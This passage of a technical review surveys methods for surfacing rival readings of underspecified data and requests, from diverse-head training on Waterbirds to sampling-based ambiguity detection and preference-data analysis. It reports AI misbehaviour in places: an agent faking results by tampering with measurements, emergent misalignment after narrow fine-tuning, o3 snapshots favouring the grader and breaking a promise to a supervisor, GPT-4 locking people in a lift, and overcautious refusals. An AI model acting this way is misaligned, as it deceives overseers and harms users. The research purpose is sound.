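They tested the three methods on six datasets in which two readings fit every source label. These included stacked pictures, birds on matching backgrounds, faces in which hair colour went with gender, and sentence pairs in which words like "never" went with contradiction. For each dataset, they made versions of the target data with mix rates of 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and ran each method with three random seeds. They then measured how accurately the two heads matched the two readings, using test labels to decide which head stood for which reading.

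The results mostly followed the table. DivDis did best at a mix rate of 0.5 and D-BAT at 1, and both got worse as the rate moved away from those values. ACE with a bound of 0.5 beat the other methods at mix rates of 0.5 and above but did poorly below that. With a bound of 0.1, it was the best method at a mix rate of 0.1, but its accuracy fell as the rate rose. So a bound that is too low can reduce accuracy, as can one that is too high, even though a low bound never breaks the condition.

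Benoit and colleagues had already found the same pattern for DivDis and D-BAT, and they had no competing method to promote. On stacked digits and vehicles, each method's accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points when the mix rate moved away from the best one for that method. Adjusting the weight of the diversity term or the number of heads did not make up for the loss.

A hospital that has never thought about drains can't know how often L and D disagree. Daniels and colleagues suggest running ACE with a range of bounds and watching its loss on held-back data, which should stay about level until the bound exceeds the true mix rate and then rise. The signal was very strong on artificial datasets and moderately strong on more realistic ones. However, they knew the true mix rates when they chose the cut-off for what counts as a rise, and they call it "somewhat ad-hoc". The procedure also takes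 many training runs.

### Birds on the wrong background

The standard benchmark is Waterbirds, a set of images made by pasting photographs of waterbirds and landbirds onto pictures of water or land. In the training set, all but 240 of the 4,795 birds are on the matching background. The usual measure is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever of the four combinations of bird and background the model classifies least accurately.

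Lee and colleagues removed the 240 exceptions, so that bird and background fitted the labels equally well. Worst-group accuracy was then 7.0% with ordinary training, far below the 50% expected from guessing, and 82.4% with DivDis. Two independently trained networks reached 34.8%, and choosing between them with DivDis's selection step raised this only to 36.0%. Most of the gain therefore came from training the heads to differ, since choosing with labels didn't help much when neither network followed the right rule.

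They also compared DivDis with two other methods, adding a few labelled target images to the training data and retraining only the network's last layer on them. On Waterbirds and a dataset of faces, both with the exceptions removed, DivDis with 4 labels did better than either method with 128. This is the most encouraging result for anyone who wants to ask people fewer questions, but the conditions suited DivDis because the unlabelled birds were on the wrong background about half the time, close to the mix rate it assumes.

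Daniels and colleagues ran all three methods on the original Waterbirds, with the exceptions left in. The last column below shows how well the models could also predict the background.

| Method | Worst-group accuracy (%) | Accuracy on background (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ACE, bound 0.5 | 70.9 ± 2.3 | 90.7 ± 1.1 |
| DivDis | 67.7 ± 8.1 | 72.9 ± 1.3 |
| ACE, bound 0.1 | 53.9 ± 12.8 | 74.0 ± 3.6 |
| Ordinary training | 51.1 ± 10.2 | 63.1 ± 2.9 |
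| D-BAT | 33.1 ± 23.4 | 68.7 ± 1.5 |

The gap between ACE and DivDis in worst-group accuracy is smaller than the spread in DivDis's results. The gap on backgrounds is much clearer, and it matters for surfacing because a person will recognize the rival reading more easily if the other head represents it cleanly. ACE's advantage depends on choosing the right bound, and with a bound of 0.1 it did little better than ordinary training.

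The scores depend heavily on who ran the experiment. Lee and colleagues reported a worst-group accuracy of at least 81% for DivDis on this benchmark when they tuned its settings with labelled target images. Daniels and colleagues tuned it without such labels, which may explain much of the difference. Pagliardini and colleagues reported a test accuracy of 88.7% for D-BAT on Waterbirds, but its average accuracy in the later experiment was 60.2%.

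Some of the people comparing the methods also have a commercial interest in the outcome. Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman, who co-wrote the 2025 ACE paper, are at Aligned AI, which partly funded the work, and the paper describes the method as "patent pending". An earlier paper, *CoinRun* (2023), concluded after a test in one environment that ACE "could scale to a full solution of goal misgeneralisation". The 2025 paper is more modest and is frank about the method's limits, but an independent replication of its comparisons would be useful.

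Lee and colleagues also tried DivDis on real chest X-rays with and without drains. For patients with a collapsed lung but no drain, the AUC rose from 0.717 with ordinary training to 0.737, while for those with a drain it fell from 0.904 to 0.902. The gain is small, and it relied on prior knowledge of the shortcut, because the team chose the unlabelled images so that half showed a drain. A hospital could do this only if it already knew to ask about drains.

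Daniels and colleagues also used ACE to detect when an AI agent has faked a good outcome by tampering with the measurements. ACE came within one percentage point of the best specialized detector on one dataset but trailed it on another.

### Different in the wrong way

The heads can satisfy all these losses by disagreeing about something irrelevant. In the hospital, one might depend on the brightness of the scan and another on the patient's position, as long as both fit the source labels. Daniels and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation. They hope that the concepts people use correspond to gaps between clusters of images. If so, confident disagreement should favour those concepts, but nothing in the loss refers to what people care about.

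Benoit and colleagues prove that diversity alone does not guarantee an accurate head. For example, if the right answer is yes for all four target images, one head could answer no to all four, and six others could each answer yes to a different pair. Any two of these seven heads agree on at most half of the images, so they are diverse by that measure, but none gets more than half right. The paper shows that, in general, a set can contain nearly twice as many diverse heads as there are target images without any head doing better than guessing.

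In practice two heads often do find the intended reading, so something else must be leading them to it. Benoit and colleagues conclude that it is the network's design and what it learned in earlier training on other data. They compared several pretrained networks on Waterbirds without the exceptions and on pictures of household and office objects. The second-best network scored up to 20 points lower than the best, and no network was best on both datasets. A network's score on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, was a poor predictor of how well it would do. The top ImageNet scorer did much worse than the best choice in every case, and the third-best failed completely with DivDis on both datasets.

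The best network also depends on the unlabelled data. In another experiment, Benoit and colleagues used the same training images with two different sets of unlabelled images. With one set, D-BAT reached 89.2% using a simple fully connected network and 56.7% using ResNet18, a common image classifier. With the other, the fully connected network reached 55.4% and ResNet18 reached 77.0%. Someone choosing a network for a new problem would have to search again, and would need labelled target data to know when the search had succeeded.

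These findings fit the preference for simple rules that makes retrained copies so alike. Pagliardini and colleagues describe D-BAT as looking among the few simplest rules instead of taking only the simplest. That might be enough to find L after D, if the edge of the lung is the next simplest thing to learn. D-BAT could still miss a complicated reading if there are several simpler ones.

Adding heads may help a model hold more readings, but someone has to choose the number of heads before training. Lee and colleagues tested two and four heads on collages of four pictures (a digit, a house number, a piece of clothing and a vehicle), each of which predicted the label perfectly in the source data. Two heads could not cover all four readings. Four heads did better, but the best of them reached only 53.4% on the vehicles, barely above guessing. Lee and colleagues stress that the number of heads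 has to be right, which is hard to ensure when the aim is to discover how many readings there are.

Benoit and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement beyond two heads on their benchmarks, and DivDis performed worse as they increased the number of heads to 64. Adding heads is also harder with ACE because it treats each combination of disagreeing answers separately. Two heads can disagree in 2 ways and five in 2⁵ − 2 = 30, and each combination needs its own images and its own share of the bound. All the ACE experiments used two heads.

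### Later methods and larger models

Several later methods try to loosen these restrictions. *Leveraging Diffusion Disentangled Representations to Mitigate Shortcuts in Underspecified Visual Tasks* uses generated images instead of collected target images. An image generator can vary cues separately even when they nearly always occur together in its training data, so it could in principle produce an image that shows the drain without the collapsed lung. Models trained this way were about as diverse as those from methods that need extra data. This would help a hospital that has no suitable unlabelled images, though generated images may contain combinations that never occur in real patients.

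Another approach is to train many heads and keep all of them. Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*, put 100 heads on a reward model, a language model that scores how much people would like a response. The heads add only 0.03% to its size. The team adds the output of a fixed, randomly initialized network to each head, which keeps the heads from becoming identical without a loss term that pushes them apart. When a new user labels a few examples, each head gets a weight proportional to e^(−errors). If there were only two heads, one with no errors and one with three, they would get 95% and 5% of the weight, so the second reading would stay available in case later answers favoured it. Reweighting raised accuracy by 20% across 32 sets of personal preferences. It cannot recover what the user wants if none of the heads, alone or combined, comes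 close to it.

Relying on random starting points for variety is risky. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) describes how heads on a frozen network can drift towards the same answers because they all receive the same features and labels. Its remedy, which resembles D-BAT's, is to train the heads to agree on clean, familiar images and disagree elsewhere.

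*Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (Shamsi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to models that keep adjusting themselves to unlabelled images after training. Five runs of one such method, differing only in random seed, scored almost identically on the method's own measure of success, but their accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%. The paper's solution is to keep several adjusted versions, push them to differ and average their predictions, which improved accuracy by between 1 and 4 points. Averaging makes sense if the aim is one good answer, but when one version answers yes and another no, it produces a "maybe" that doesn't show there were two definite readings to choose between.

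Whether training for diversity helps language models that generate text is less clear. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) tried several ways of making the members of an ensemble differ. A method that rewarded different internal features clearly beat independently trained networks on images, but neither it nor three other methods did so on language modelling. Yunis measured how well the ensembles predicted unfamiliar text, though, so they could have contained distinct readings that this score didn't show.

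ACE might have a particular problem here because it can only amplify differences that already exist. With a large language model, the practical options are to add heads to an already trained network or to retrain the last part of it several times. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) compares models that branch off the same training run at different points. The later they branch, the less they differ, and the decline follows a power law. Heads that start from a finished model may therefore give ACE very little disagreement to amplify.

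## Does a language model show when a request has several readings?

Sampling a language model repeatedly produces varied answers with less computation than training extra heads. The model assigns a probability to each possible next word and picks one partly at random, so it can answer the same request differently each time. Requests can be underspecified, just as training data can. For example, "Write a function to sort a list of elements" fits both ascending and descending order. If repeated answers split between the two, a system could detect both readings without retraining.

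### Grouping the answers

Mu, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *ClarifyGPT*, apply this idea to computer programs. Their system works in four steps:

1. A language model writes some test inputs for the requested program, and simple rules vary them, for instance by adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list.
2. The model writes several programs for the same request.
3. The system runs every program on the inputs and groups together those that give the same outputs.
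4. If there is more than one group, the model compares a program from each and writes questions for the user.

For the sorting request, ClarifyGPT asked only whether the order should be ascending or descending. Another tool, which questions users about every request, asked five questions, including which programming language the user preferred, although the request came with a line of Python.

ClarifyGPT, run with GPT-4 on a collection of short Python exercises called MBPP, flagged 140 of 427 exercises as ambiguous. Ten people answered its questions, using tests that showed what each program should do, and the share of exercises solved rose from 71.0% to 80.8%. The method assumes that a request is ambiguous exactly when the programs the model writes for it behave differently.

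Answers in ordinary language can't be run, so they need a different grouping rule. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, put two answers in the same group if each implies the other, and use a smaller language model to judge this. They then calculate the "semantic entropy" of the groups,

*H* = −Σ *p*(*c*) ln *p*(*c*),

where *p*(*c*) is the total probability of the answers in group *c*. This is zero when all the answers mean the same thing, and it rises as they spread over more meanings. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of France and answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.4 and "London" with probability 0.1. Treating these as three different answers gives an entropy of 0.94, but merging the first two reduces it to 0.33.

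Grouping therefore removes differences that are only in wording before anyone has to look at them. For code, it also removes differences between programs that produce the same output in different ways. Lee and colleagues' comparison of functions on the target data is a similar filter, and both are crude. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some answers gave the full date, 1 October 1998, and others only the year. Their method put these in separate groups, though the difference probably didn't matter.

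### Ten matching programs, all wrong

Sometimes all the samples fall into one group even though the request has several readings. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (Richter and Papadakis, 2026) calls this semantic collapse. It is benign if the programs in the group do what the user intended, and detrimental if they don't. The samples alone can't show which kind it is.

Their main example is an MBPP exercise that asks for a function to find the maximum value in a mixed list, which can contain whole numbers, decimals and text. The request doesn't say what "maximum" means for such a list. Here are three readings applied to two lists:

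| Reading | "pear", 4, 9.5, 7 | "pear", 4, 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest whole number | 7 | 7 |
| Largest number of any kind | 9.5 | 7 |
| Last piece of text in alphabetical order | "pear" | "pear" |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently wrote programs that return the largest number of any kind, but the exercise's tests require the largest whole number. The model's guess was reasonable, perhaps more natural than the intended reading, but nothing in the samples showed that it was a guess. ClarifyGPT would have put all the samples in one group and asked no question. Even if the samples had included both numerical readings, ClarifyGPT would have grouped them together if it had tested them on an input like the second list.

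Richter and Papadakis tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B on 378 MBPP exercises, 164 Python tasks from HumanEval and 182 recent competition problems from LiveCodeBench. They also used versions of all three collections with deliberately underspecified descriptions. For MBPP, one version had ambiguous descriptions, one left out requirements and one had contradictory requirements. Each model wrote programs one at a time until one behaved differently from the earlier ones or it had written ten that all behaved alike. The temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is, was 0.8.

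Detrimental collapse occurred even with the original descriptions, which researchers generally assume to be clear. It affected 10–16% of MBPP tasks (depending on the model), at least 3% of HumanEval tasks and 18–32% of LiveCodeBench tasks. With underspecified MBPP descriptions, the range was 23–55%. GPT-4.1-mini's rates were 23.0% for ambiguous descriptions, 32.3% for incomplete ones and 49.7% for contradictory ones.

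These figures count every task on which the model settled on a single wrong program, including tasks it interpreted correctly but couldn't solve. This matters most for LiveCodeBench, where the problems are hard and making the descriptions less clear hardly changed the rate. The rise on MBPP is better evidence of misreading, because the descriptions changed but the intended programs didn't.

Disagreement among samples is still a useful sign, since the programs differed more on average when the description was underspecified. But agreement does not show that a request was clear, because between 50% and 73% of the underspecified MBPP tasks still produced a single group, which was sometimes the right one and sometimes not.

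Taking more samples helps only a little because it can still miss a rare reading, as retraining a model 100 times can. After ten matching samples, we can be 95% confident only that the chance of the next one differing is at most 26%. Lowering this bound to 1% takes about 300 samples per task, which Richter and Papadakis estimate would cost over $391 for the MBPP tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with $13 for ten. Even with that bound, the request could have readings that the model almost never produces. In 25 attempts at each task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote at least one correct program for 52% of the ambiguous MBPP tasks, compared with 85% of the originals.

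Richter and Papadakis also simulated ClarifyGPT's conversations, using GPT-4.1-mini to write the programs and a language model that knew the intended program to play the user. On the ambiguous MBPP tasks, the questions raised the success rate from 36.4% to 51.3%, compared with the 75.8% that GPT-4.1-mini achieved with the original descriptions. A conversation ended only when all the sampled programs agreed, so the remaining 48.7% of tasks ended in agreement on a wrong program. This happened partly because ClarifyGPT bases its questions on differences between the sampled programs. If two programs share a basic misreading and differ only on an unusual input, the question will be about that input.

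Stronger models released since these three may guess the intended reading more often, which would make more of the collapse harmless, but their samples won't necessarily be more varied. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the paper calls one of the most capable coding models, collapsed more often than the other two on every underspecified version of MBPP and HumanEval when each model wrote up to 25 programs.

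### Ambiguous questions in ordinary language

Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to catch answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, and they say it does not help when a model is consistently wrong. *Semantic Energy* (2025) gives an example in which five identical wrong answers have a semantic entropy of zero. Semantic entropy also does poorly at a different task, detecting ambiguous questions. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Detect Before You Disambiguate*, using three models and two sets of text questions. Semantic entropy's AUC for ranking ambiguous questions above clear ones was between 0.49 and 0.56, where guessing would give 0.5.

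A model's answers can vary even when the question is clear. When Farquhar and colleagues asked a model what the protein STARD10 does, it gave a different function each time. The model evidently lacked this information, so asking the user what they meant would not have helped.

A common remedy is to have a language model rephrase the question several times and compare the answers. Chen and colleagues argue that this can remove the ambiguity before it is measured. Given "When did the team win the championship?", a model may rephrase the question so that it refers to one particular team. They propose mechanical edits instead, such as swapping a word for a dictionary synonym or replacing "who" with "which person". In a test on questions about images, these edits gave an AUC of 0.708, compared with 0.637 for a model's paraphrases.

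On text questions, however, mechanical edits reached an AUC of only 0.50 to 0.65. They did better on one set of image questions, reaching up to 0.79, but still missed 164 of the 540 ambiguous ones. Nearly all of the missed questions were unclear about which object they meant. In many cases the model seems to have picked the most obvious object and stuck with it through every edit, much as Claude Sonnet 4.5 stuck with the largest number.

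### Writing out the readings first

Another approach is to have a model list several possible meanings of a request before anything answers it. Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition*, call each fully spelled-out meaning an intent. For a single model, they split the uncertainty about the answer into two parts:

*H*(answer) = average *H*(answer, given the intent) + specification uncertainty.

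Specification uncertainty is the part that would disappear, on average, if the user said what they meant. (With several models, there is a third part for the disagreement between them.)

If a model always takes "Who won the race?" to mean the same race, and every sampled answer gives the same winner, the entropy of its answers is zero. If a second model writes out two equally likely races, and the first model always gives one winner for one race and a different winner for the other, the entropy is 1 bit. All of it is specification uncertainty, because naming the race would settle the answer. If only one race is possible and the first model's answers are split evenly between two winners, the entropy is also 1 bit, but none of it is specification uncertainty, and asking the user a question would probably not help.

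Vashurin and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Luna write five possible intents for each question and smaller models answer them. On AmbigQA, a set of questions that people have labelled as ambiguous or clear, specification uncertainty gave an AUC of 0.60 to 0.67, while uncertainty measured on the original question alone stayed near 0.50, or chance. Even the best score means that about one in three pairs of an ambiguous and a clear question is ranked in the wrong order.

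In a second test, they removed the key information from a passage and asked about that information. Specification uncertainty then reached 0.77 to 0.79, but uncertainty on the original question alone reached 0.73 to 0.78. Models may be more uncertain when a fact is missing than when a question has two meanings and they can answer either one.

The method also depends on the list of intents. If all five describe the same race, specification uncertainty will be zero however ambiguous the question is. Chen and colleagues raised a similar objection to paraphrasing, although explicitly asking for different meanings should make the problem less likely. Comparing the two papers' scores can't show whether it does, because Chen and colleagues added a Wikipedia passage to each AmbigQA question, which often pushed the model towards one meaning. A high score shows only that the answer depends on what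 the user meant, and whether to ask the user also depends on the stakes.

### Signals inside the model

Richter and Papadakis point out that samples can't show whether a model fails to represent the other readings or represents them without expressing them. If it does represent them, a probe might detect the ambiguity. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict something from a model's hidden states, the numbers the model computes as it processes a request.

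In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) trained probes on six open-weight models to detect questions that can't be answered from the information given. Some were maths problems with a quantity missing, and others were questions about a passage that didn't contain the answer. Each reading of the mixed-list request has an answer, so a probe that detects unanswerable questions might not flag it.

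The probes transferred well between similar datasets. A probe trained on one set of maths problems scored an AUC of 0.77 to 0.97 on another, and transfer between two sets of passages gave 0.77 to 0.90. Transfer between maths and passages depended heavily on the model and on which layer the probe read, with some scores above 0.9 and others below 0.5.

Kamiński and colleagues built 423 conversations in which a user reveals the requirements of a task one message at a time. Probes trained on single questions failed on these conversations, usually signalling a message or two too early that the model had enough information. Probes trained on the conversations did much better, with an AUC of about 0.93 overall. But when the team compared messages at the same point in a conversation, a classifier that used only the user's words did about as well, so reading the model's internal state may have added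 little.

The team then used the conversation-trained probes to decide when four of the models should ask a clarifying question. Between 74% and 88% of these questions came when information was missing, compared with under 60% of questions asked at random moments. But the probe-timed questions clearly improved the final answers for only two of the four models and made them worse for one. A prompt that restated everything the user had said, given before the model answered, scored higher for all four, though clearly higher for only two. Replacing the probe with the true labels raised the success rate by at most 8 percentage points, so better detection alone would have helped only modestly. The larger problem was that the models often used the user's answers poorly.

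## How can rival readings of a language model's training data be found?

A user can say which sort order they had in mind, but only the developer who chose a model's thousands of training examples can say what it should have learned from them. Developers often don't discover a second reading of the examples until the model has followed it.

Suppose a medical school wants a model that writes convincing but wrong medical advice, so that students can practise spotting the errors. The model should still be truthful when it grades the students' answers. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) gives this as an example of a skill a developer might want to teach without side effects. The training examples all contain bad advice, so they fit both a narrow reading, "write bad medical advice when asked to", and a broad one, "be harmful".

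Models often take the broad reading, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues showed that fine-tuning on insecure code can make a model misbehave on unrelated subjects. According to *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026), other teams have since produced the same effect with bad medical advice and with examples of tricks that earn a high score without doing the task. That paper studies a milder version, in which a developer deliberately teaches a model one narrow stance and gets a broad ideology as a side effect.

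Models don't always learn the broad reading. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuning on insecure code produced significant misalignment in 28% of model and random seed combinations, while fine-tuning on reckless medical advice produced it in all 12 models. With code, the misalignment appeared about 93% of the way through training, and stopping early avoided it in 71% of cases. With medical advice, it appeared about 39% of the way through, and no stopping point avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the trained skill. The medical result is weaker evidence of a broad reading than it looks, because the misalignment benchmark covered subjects close to patient safety.

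Retraining with new seeds might therefore show a developer that the code examples allow more than one reading, but it probably wouldn't show this for the medical examples. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule to look for other solutions to one narrow fine-tuning task. They found no strong runs that fitted the training data about as well and behaved better elsewhere. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* summarizes work by Soligo and colleagues, who found that the broad solution is easier for the model, much as position was easier than shape for the network that sorted stars from moons. A developer needs to examine the data or design a test to find the reading that the model doesn't learn.

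### Describing what the data reward

Much of the training data for chat models consists of comparisons. A person sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one, and the developer trains the model to write more responses like the winners. The labels record which response won but not why. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, list the possible reasons in words:

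1. They convert each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one response's numbers from the other's.
2. They train a small network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild these differences from 32 features, using only about four for any one pair.
3. They show a language model five pairs in which a feature is strong and have it describe the feature, for instance as "uses emojis". They then check the description against other pairs.
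4. They estimate how much each feature affects the chance of winning.

The last step fits the equation

*P*(first response wins) = σ(α + β*z* + γ*ℓ*),

where *z* is the strength of the feature, *ℓ* is the difference in length between the responses, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. If β is positive, people tended to prefer responses with the feature, even after allowing for length.

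The first three steps show which preferences a dataset could measure, without using the labels. If the two responses in every pair are both secular or both traditional, then "people prefer secular answers" and "people prefer traditional answers" both fit the labels, however many there are. The method finds only features that vary, so it will not list this gap, and a person has to notice that the feature is missing.

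Such gaps depend on how the dataset's makers produced the responses. The prompt writers for two datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, had the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses came from 21 models and differed mostly in style, tone and whether the model answered at all. For Community Alignment, a single model wrote four responses with deliberately diverse values, and these differed much more in content.

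The fourth step can turn up readings that nobody intended. In Community Alignment, emphasizing sustainability lowered a response's chance of winning by 34 percentage points. When Movva and colleagues looked at the examples, sustainability mostly had nothing to do with the prompt. Indifference to the environment seems a less likely explanation, since 75% of the people choosing between responses described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. The labels therefore fit both "avoid sustainability" and "avoid irrelevant material", which disagree when someone asks for help planning a low-carbon holiday. The method found that sustainability affected the choices, but people had to read the examples to find the second reading.

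Another dataset, HH-RLHF, has a 14-point penalty for responses that express uncertainty or deflect the question, and a 7-point preference for direct advice over clarifying questions. The intended lesson may have been to help where possible, but a model could learn never to sound unsure, which would make it less likely to ask people which reading they meant.

The features account for about two-thirds of what a reward model can predict beyond guessing. Their average AUC is 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model trained on the same choices and 0.5 for guessing. The remaining third could contain readings that none of the descriptions mention. Movva and colleagues also left out questions with objectively correct answers, such as coding problems, because their numerical summaries of text are unlikely to capture correctness. The method would therefore be poor at detecting that a set of programs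 is insecure.

Three outside researchers rated 41 of 47 features that predicted people's choices as helpful, which suggests that about 13% are of little use. But a feature can help someone understand a dataset without raising a question the developer needs to answer. The preference for headings and bold type in LMArena, a dataset of public votes between chatbots, probably doesn't raise one. Neither does the overall preference for bulleted lists in Community Alignment, since a developer can let each user choose the format. An estimated 18% of the annotators there preferred paragraphs. An earlier method, *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024), also turned preference data into written principles, but it found fewer significant preferences in a comparison by Movva and colleagues. It missed one that clearly matters, the LMArena voters' dislike of refusals, including refusals of toxic requests.

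### Comparing answers to one rulebook

Developers also train models to follow written rules, which can have several readings too. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for such cases by comparing 12 models from four companies. They started from a list of 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models express in real conversations, such as "diplomatic cooperation". They drew 150,000 random pairs of these values and had language models write requests that force a choice between the two. In one, a user wants a paragraph promising the board, with no caveats, that moving to the cloud will save 50% on IT costs.

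Another model then scored each answer from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it), separately for the two values. The disagreement on a request *x* is

*D*(*x*) = the larger of SD(scores for value 1) and SD(scores for value 2),

where SD is the standard deviation across models. If six models score 5 on the first value and six score 2, the standard deviation is 1.5, which is the threshold for high disagreement. Out of about 300,000 requests, more than 70,000 showed substantial disagreement across most of the models.

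Models from different companies may disagree because their companies want different things, so it is more useful to compare the five OpenAI models, all trained to follow the same rulebook, OpenAI's Model Spec. Three models judged by majority vote whether each answer complied with it. One of the judges, o3, was also one of the five models being judged. The table counts an answer as failing if the judges found it non-compliant or ambiguous.

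| Requests | All five answers pass | Some pass and some fail | All five fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 76.1% | 22.8% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among the OpenAI models | 17.9% | 77.0% | 5.1% |

When five quite different answers to a request all fail, the rules themselves may be flawed. For some requests, answering broke a safety rule because the information could do harm, while refusing broke the rule to "assume best intentions". A developer would want to know about such contradictions. Disagreement makes them nearly five times easier to find, but requests that expose them are still only about one in 20 of those with high disagreement.

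In the middle column, at least one model found an acceptable answer, so the rules may have been clear and the other models may have broken them. That would be a fault in the models rather than a rival reading.

When every answer passes the check, the rulebook doesn't distinguish between them, but their differences may still be important. In one such case, a user in danger asked how to build a weapon for self-defence from household items. Every model refused to explain how to make a firearm. Some suggested other ways to stay safe and others offered nothing more, a difference that could matter a great deal to that user.

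These counts also depend on the judges, which agreed with each other only 68% to 77% of the time. For example, one model wrote a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, as the user wanted. OpenAI's o3 judged the answer compliant because it contained no falsehoods, while Claude 4 Sonnet judged that leaving out well-established theories broke the rule on factual accuracy. Among the requests with the most disagreement, all five answers failed for 9.7% of requests by majority vote, but for 49.4% if one judge's objection was enough.

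Comparing models' answers misses readings that all the models share. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues argue that the refusals broke the rulebook's instruction to present any point on a spectrum of opinion, and that the rulebook tells models to help in a similar case about a tobacco company. One could reply that whether vaccines do more harm than good is a question of fact, not opinion. The developer could say which reading it meant, but no one would have found the ambiguity by comparing the models' answers.

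One can also compare interpreters of a single rule, instead of models that follow a rulebook. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) borrows this idea from law. In its opening example, GPT-4 controls a lift and must obey Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let a human come to harm. When GPT-4 is told that a deadly virus is spreading outside, it locks a couple in the lift to keep them safe.

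In a study by He and colleagues, five models judged whether responses in real conversations complied with 56 rules adapted from the constitution that Anthropic wrote for Claude. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. For the rule that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", that share was more than 85%.

Many of these disagreements are probably trivial, because the conversations were a random sample of ordinary chats and most had little to do with most of the rules. For example, two judges can easily differ on whether a cake recipe shows a desire to benefit humanity, but no one needs to resolve that disagreement.

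The team then tried to remove the disagreements by rewriting the rules. They had one model judge each conversation under 12 interpretive strategies taken from legal practice, such as reading a rule narrowly or broadly, and measured the entropy of the 12 verdicts. Another model proposed new wordings to lower the entropy. One rule originally required responses to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty. The new version forbids responses that "promote or condone" them, and the average entropy fell from 0.265 to 0.027.

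The new wording settles the trivial cases, because a cake recipe doesn't oppose torture but doesn't promote it either. It also settles the nontrivial case of a user asking whether torture is ever justified. The old rule seems to require the model to argue against torture, while the new one would let it stay neutral. Most of the seven reviewers saw no substantial change of meaning in the rewritten rules the team selected. But the procedure selects wording that makes the interpreters agree, and He and colleagues acknowledge that this wording may not match what the rule's author intended. A developer could use the same 12 strategies to find the disputed cases and then decide them personally.

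### Building a test that separates two readings

Sometimes a developer already suspects a particular rival reading. In reinforcement learning, a program called a grader often assigns the reward. The developers hope the model learns to do what they and the users want, but it could instead learn to do whatever it believes the grader rewards. Both readings lead to the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards the right thing, so good behaviour in training doesn't show which one the model learned.

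*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) changes what a model believes by fine-tuning it on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts that describe the conflicting preferences of the grader and the users. It doesn't just state these preferences in a prompt, because a capable model may recognize this as a test and choose whatever it thinks the testers want to see. The documents never show a model acting on the preferences, because the model being trained might copy the behaviour.

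They make two copies of the model with opposite beliefs. Here is what each reading predicts if the preferences concern quotation marks in computer code:

| The model follows | Copy 1: grader wants single, users want double | Copy 2: grader wants double, users want single |
|---|---|---|
| The users | double | single |
| The grader | single | double |
| Neither | its usual style | its usual style |

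The measure is the share of programs with single quotes from copy 1 minus the share from copy 2. It is positive if the model follows the grader, negative if it follows the users and zero if it follows neither. (For most comparisons the team converts the shares to log-odds first, because a share already close to 0% or 100% has little room to move.)

The documents have to describe both parties. An early version described only one, and models trained to please another party assumed it wanted the same thing. For example, a model that learns only that the grader likes single quotes might use them because it assumes users like them too.

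Quotation marks work well here because hardly anyone cares about them. The model has little other reason to change its style, so a change shows whose wishes it follows and can reveal an important difference between readings.

Højmark and colleagues first tried the test on three models, which they had trained to please the grader, the users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. The test usually identified the party each model had been trained to please. But the model trained to please users sided slightly with the grader on three of four sets of coding tasks. The researchers attribute this to the model's training rather than the test, and they may be right. Even so, the test remains least well checked on models trained to please users, the kind developers hope to have.

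They then tested four snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later snapshots favored the grader over each of the other parties more than earlier snapshots did. The results changed much less when the grader was not involved.

A second experiment used a difference that does matter. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and could then finish its task only by breaking the promise. When the documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, the latest snapshot broke its promise 87% of the time. When they said the reverse, the rate was 9%. For the earliest snapshot, the rates were 40% and 24%. This is fairly strong evidence that the latest snapshot's honesty depended on what the documents said the grader rewarded, though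 it comes from a single training run.

A test like this produces few trivial findings, because someone chose the two readings for their importance, but it can't find a reading nobody has thought of. Højmark and colleagues note that the model might follow some other authority even more closely, such as the Model Spec. A result near zero is also hard to interpret, since the model may not have recalled the documents while working. The method also takes a lot of compute. Three coding styles, six pairs of parties and two directions required 3 × 6 × 2 = 36 fine-tuned models for each snapshot. A developer could use the methods that need less compute to suggest candidates and save this one for the few that justify the extra training.

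### Telling the model which reading was meant

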